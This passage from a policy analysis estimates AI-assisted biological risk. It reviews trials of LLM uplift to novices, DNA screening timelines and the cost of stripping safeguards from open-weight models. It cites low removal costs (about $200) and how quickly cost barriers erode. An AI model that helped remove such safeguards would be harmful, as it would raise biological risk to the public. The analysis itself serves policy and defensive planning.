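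Part of that risk would exist without AI, and no safeguard on a model can remove it. If the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.3% to 1.5% at release and stays there, the chance of at least one in ten years is 14.0%. If no rival model supplies the same help in the meantime, a one-year delay in the rise lowers this to 13.0%, and a three-month delay to 13.8%.

The estimates are very uncertain. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a later survey of 77 people in which the median for 2028 was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The estimates also covered laboratory accidents and epidemics that do $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard would do little about an accident, so it could affect only part of the 0.3%.

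### How much models help now

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work, which hardly anyone had measured before. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together simulate the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

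Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and for nearly every intermediate step, more people with models than without reached it. Combining all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

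The trial therefore gives good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also received a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up, but they had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home, whereas an attacker could take years.

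The result surprised the forecasters, whose median guess had been that 27% of the people with models would succeed. Those who answered a second survey then lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to about 0.7% if a later trial found 25% success with models and 5% without.

Models help beginners much more with biology tasks on a computer than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. Reviews and news reports, including *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), often describe this as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. Models also score well above experts on some tests. A trial co-author's post for METR (2026) notes that o3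 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, months before the laboratory trial found so little benefit.

One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another. The team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reread the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. One task began with a choice of materials, which a person can work out entirely on a computer, and the team found that the models had often given wrong advice.

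The original analysis implied that 56 people with models had chosen correctly and that 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the practical part. In the reanalysis, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, and 41% of them succeeded. Those 29 may have been the more capable participants. If so, better advice wouldn't have helped the others as much. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect.

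Nobody seems to have published such a repeat with 2026 models. The forecasters expected only 7% of people with models to succeed in one, and 11% by 2030, but they made those guesses before the reanalysis appeared. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots currently have a relatively limited effect on biological risk, according to Enikos's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. He is more worried about future models designed specifically for biology.

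If models help attackers a little now and much more later, the yearly chance of an attack rises, and a short delay in removing one model's safeguards after its release covers only the months when an attack is least likely. The same safeguard would be more valuable on a later, stronger model. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted stronger protections by late 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that their models would help with biological weapons. Some of those protections, such as monitoring users in real time, don't work for open-weight models.

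### How long the defences take

DNA screening is the defence with the clearest timetable. Laboratories order custom DNA from companies, which can check the buyer and compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms. Screening works against an attacker who needs such DNA, whichever model they used for advice.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening efforts back to 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus, and describes American policy since then as a series of reactions. Private groups had developed screening software by the mid-2000s. The government issued a framework in 2024 under which suppliers largely certified their own compliance, and in May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it.

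The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full force in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The president had set a three-month deadline for the reform, which will have taken about 29 months and still covers only people who receive federal money for life-science research. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, with binding regulations within a year of the law. Even if Congress acted early in 2027, those regulations would probably arrive in 2028.

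The new policy also applies only in the United States, and it doesn't cover older machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Endy doubts that NIST, the standards agency that must test the screening software, will have enough money to do the work in time. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, hopes that foreign suppliers will adopt screening anyway to sell to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

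Screening software also needs continual updates. In October 2025, researchers showed that it could miss some proteins redesigned by AI, though they didn't show that these proteins would be dangerous. The software's makers had sent out fixes before the study appeared, so defenders used their head start in this case. But attackers will presumably get better design tools, and someone has to keep paying for the updates.

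Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and in 2021 the G7 countries endorsed a goal of 100 days for future epidemics. Those 100 days begin when scientists identify a new disease, not when a developer publishes a model, so a safeguard can't shorten them. But a delay can provide more time to prepare factories, clinical trials and adaptable vaccine designs, which takes years.

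Disease detection and protective equipment have no completion date. A monitoring programme finds outbreaks only while somebody funds it, and masks in a warehouse eventually expire. How soon these defences are ready depends mostly on when a government decides to fund them. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness because they protect people from natural epidemics as well as deliberate ones. Governments therefore have a reason to start now, without waiting for evidence about AI.

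There are some signs that work on defences is starting. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to speed up the discovery of vaccines and medicines. AI companies also give vetted researchers access to advanced abilities on the companies' servers, so a safeguard on an open-weight model needn't stop vaccine research, though it will inconvenience scientists who can't get that access.

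The forecasts give a rough idea of how much such defences would reduce the risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts synthesise an influenza virus. That estimate dropped to 0.4% if governments made DNA screening compulsory and AI companies kept their best models closed and made them hard to trick into giving dangerous answers. Open-weight developers can't provide the AI companies' part of those defences, so the table below generously assumes that physical defences alone would lower the risk to 0.4%. It also assumes that they take three years to build and that the risk stays at 0.3% while the safeguard holds.

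| Safeguard holds for | Chance in ten years if work on defences starts at release | Chance in ten years if work starts when the safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|
| No time | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Three months | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| One year | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Three years | 3.6% | 6.1% |

A safeguard that lasts as long as it takes to build defences removes over two fifths of the risk, provided that construction has already started. If governments wait until the safeguard fails to start building, even a three-year delay achieves little. The history of DNA screening suggests that waiting is a real possibility, since officials acted mostly in response to events.

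### How long a cost barrier lasts

Three years is a reasonable target for how long a safeguard should last while these defences are built. One way to reach it would be to make removal too expensive for all but a few people, but the cost will fall after release as computing gets cheaper.

Epoch AI estimates that hardware delivers about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability about threefold. Together they lower the cost by a factor of 4.2 a year. If the cost falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a barrier that must stay above $B$ for $T$ years has to start at

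$$C = B \times g^{T}$$

For removal to still cost $10,000 after three years, it must initially cost about $27,000 at the slower rate and $740,000 at the faster one. The next table uses the same formula to give the number of years that removal would cost more than $10,000.

| Cost of removal at release | If costs fall 1.4-fold a year | If costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $27,000 | 3.0 years | 0.7 years |
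| $100,000 | 6.8 years | 1.6 years |
| $740,000 | 12.8 years | 3.0 years |
| $10 million | 20.5 years | 4.8 years |

Current safeguards cost far less to remove than the top row requires. The higher estimate for undoing the safeguards in *Deep Ignorance* was about $200, and a barrier that lasted three years would have to cost about 140 to 3,700 times as much to remove. Larger models may cost more to retrain, but the earlier extrapolation to 300 billion parameters gave $4,700 to $7,900, which is already below $10,000 on the day of release.

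The slower rate is probably the better guide to how fast the cost of removing a safeguard from an existing model falls. The threefold gain comes from training new models more efficiently, and someone retraining old weights would benefit from only part of it, though methods for removing safeguards are improving too. The faster rate limits how much any safeguard can be worth, because nobody needs to remove one once training an equally capable model from scratch costs less.

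Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA sequences instead of text, illustrates this limit. Researchers used it and its predecessor to help design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Evo 2 cost an estimated $10 million to train. At the faster rate, training an equivalent would cost less than $100,000 after 3.2 years and less than $10,000 after 4.8 years. At the slower rate, the same declines would take 13.7 and 20.5 years. Some estimates put the faster declines at about four and six years, but those figures don't match the rate they are based on. If efficiency keeps improving at the faster rate, even a perfect safeguard on such a model could lose most of its value within five years.

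### Whether money is what stops attackers

One objection is that someone who can pay for a laboratory, equipment and months of work won't give up over a $10,000 computing bill. Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to make biological weapons, had plenty of money. State laboratories have far more. Enikos reports that Anthropic received requests about pathogens that seem to have come from some of these laboratories, and no plausible retraining cost would deter a government.

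The best reply is that a high price deters the volunteers who would otherwise pay to remove a model's safeguards for strangers. An attacker with money but no skill in training models would then have to hire somebody, which is risky for both of them. This protection lasts only until somebody shares a copy without safeguards, and it will weaken as AI agents get better at engineering work and attackers need less outside help.

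Another possible reply is that attackers mainly lack skill, and a safeguard stops the model from teaching them. How much this matters depends on how hard the practical work is. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from their team's laboratory experience that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, and that biosecurity experts rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. Most of the trial's participants couldn't complete the core tasks in eight weeks, which is some evidence against this view, but we can't infer much from it about what a small group of trained biologists could do in a year.

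If Jia and colleagues are right, withholding a model's advice would stop fewer attackers than its developer hopes, because many could manage without it. Controlling materials would then matter more than controlling knowledge, and money would be better spent on DNA screening than on a more durable safeguard. If they are wrong and lack of advice is the main obstacle, the safeguard is valuable, but it has to last for years, and nobody has shown that a safeguard can last that long.
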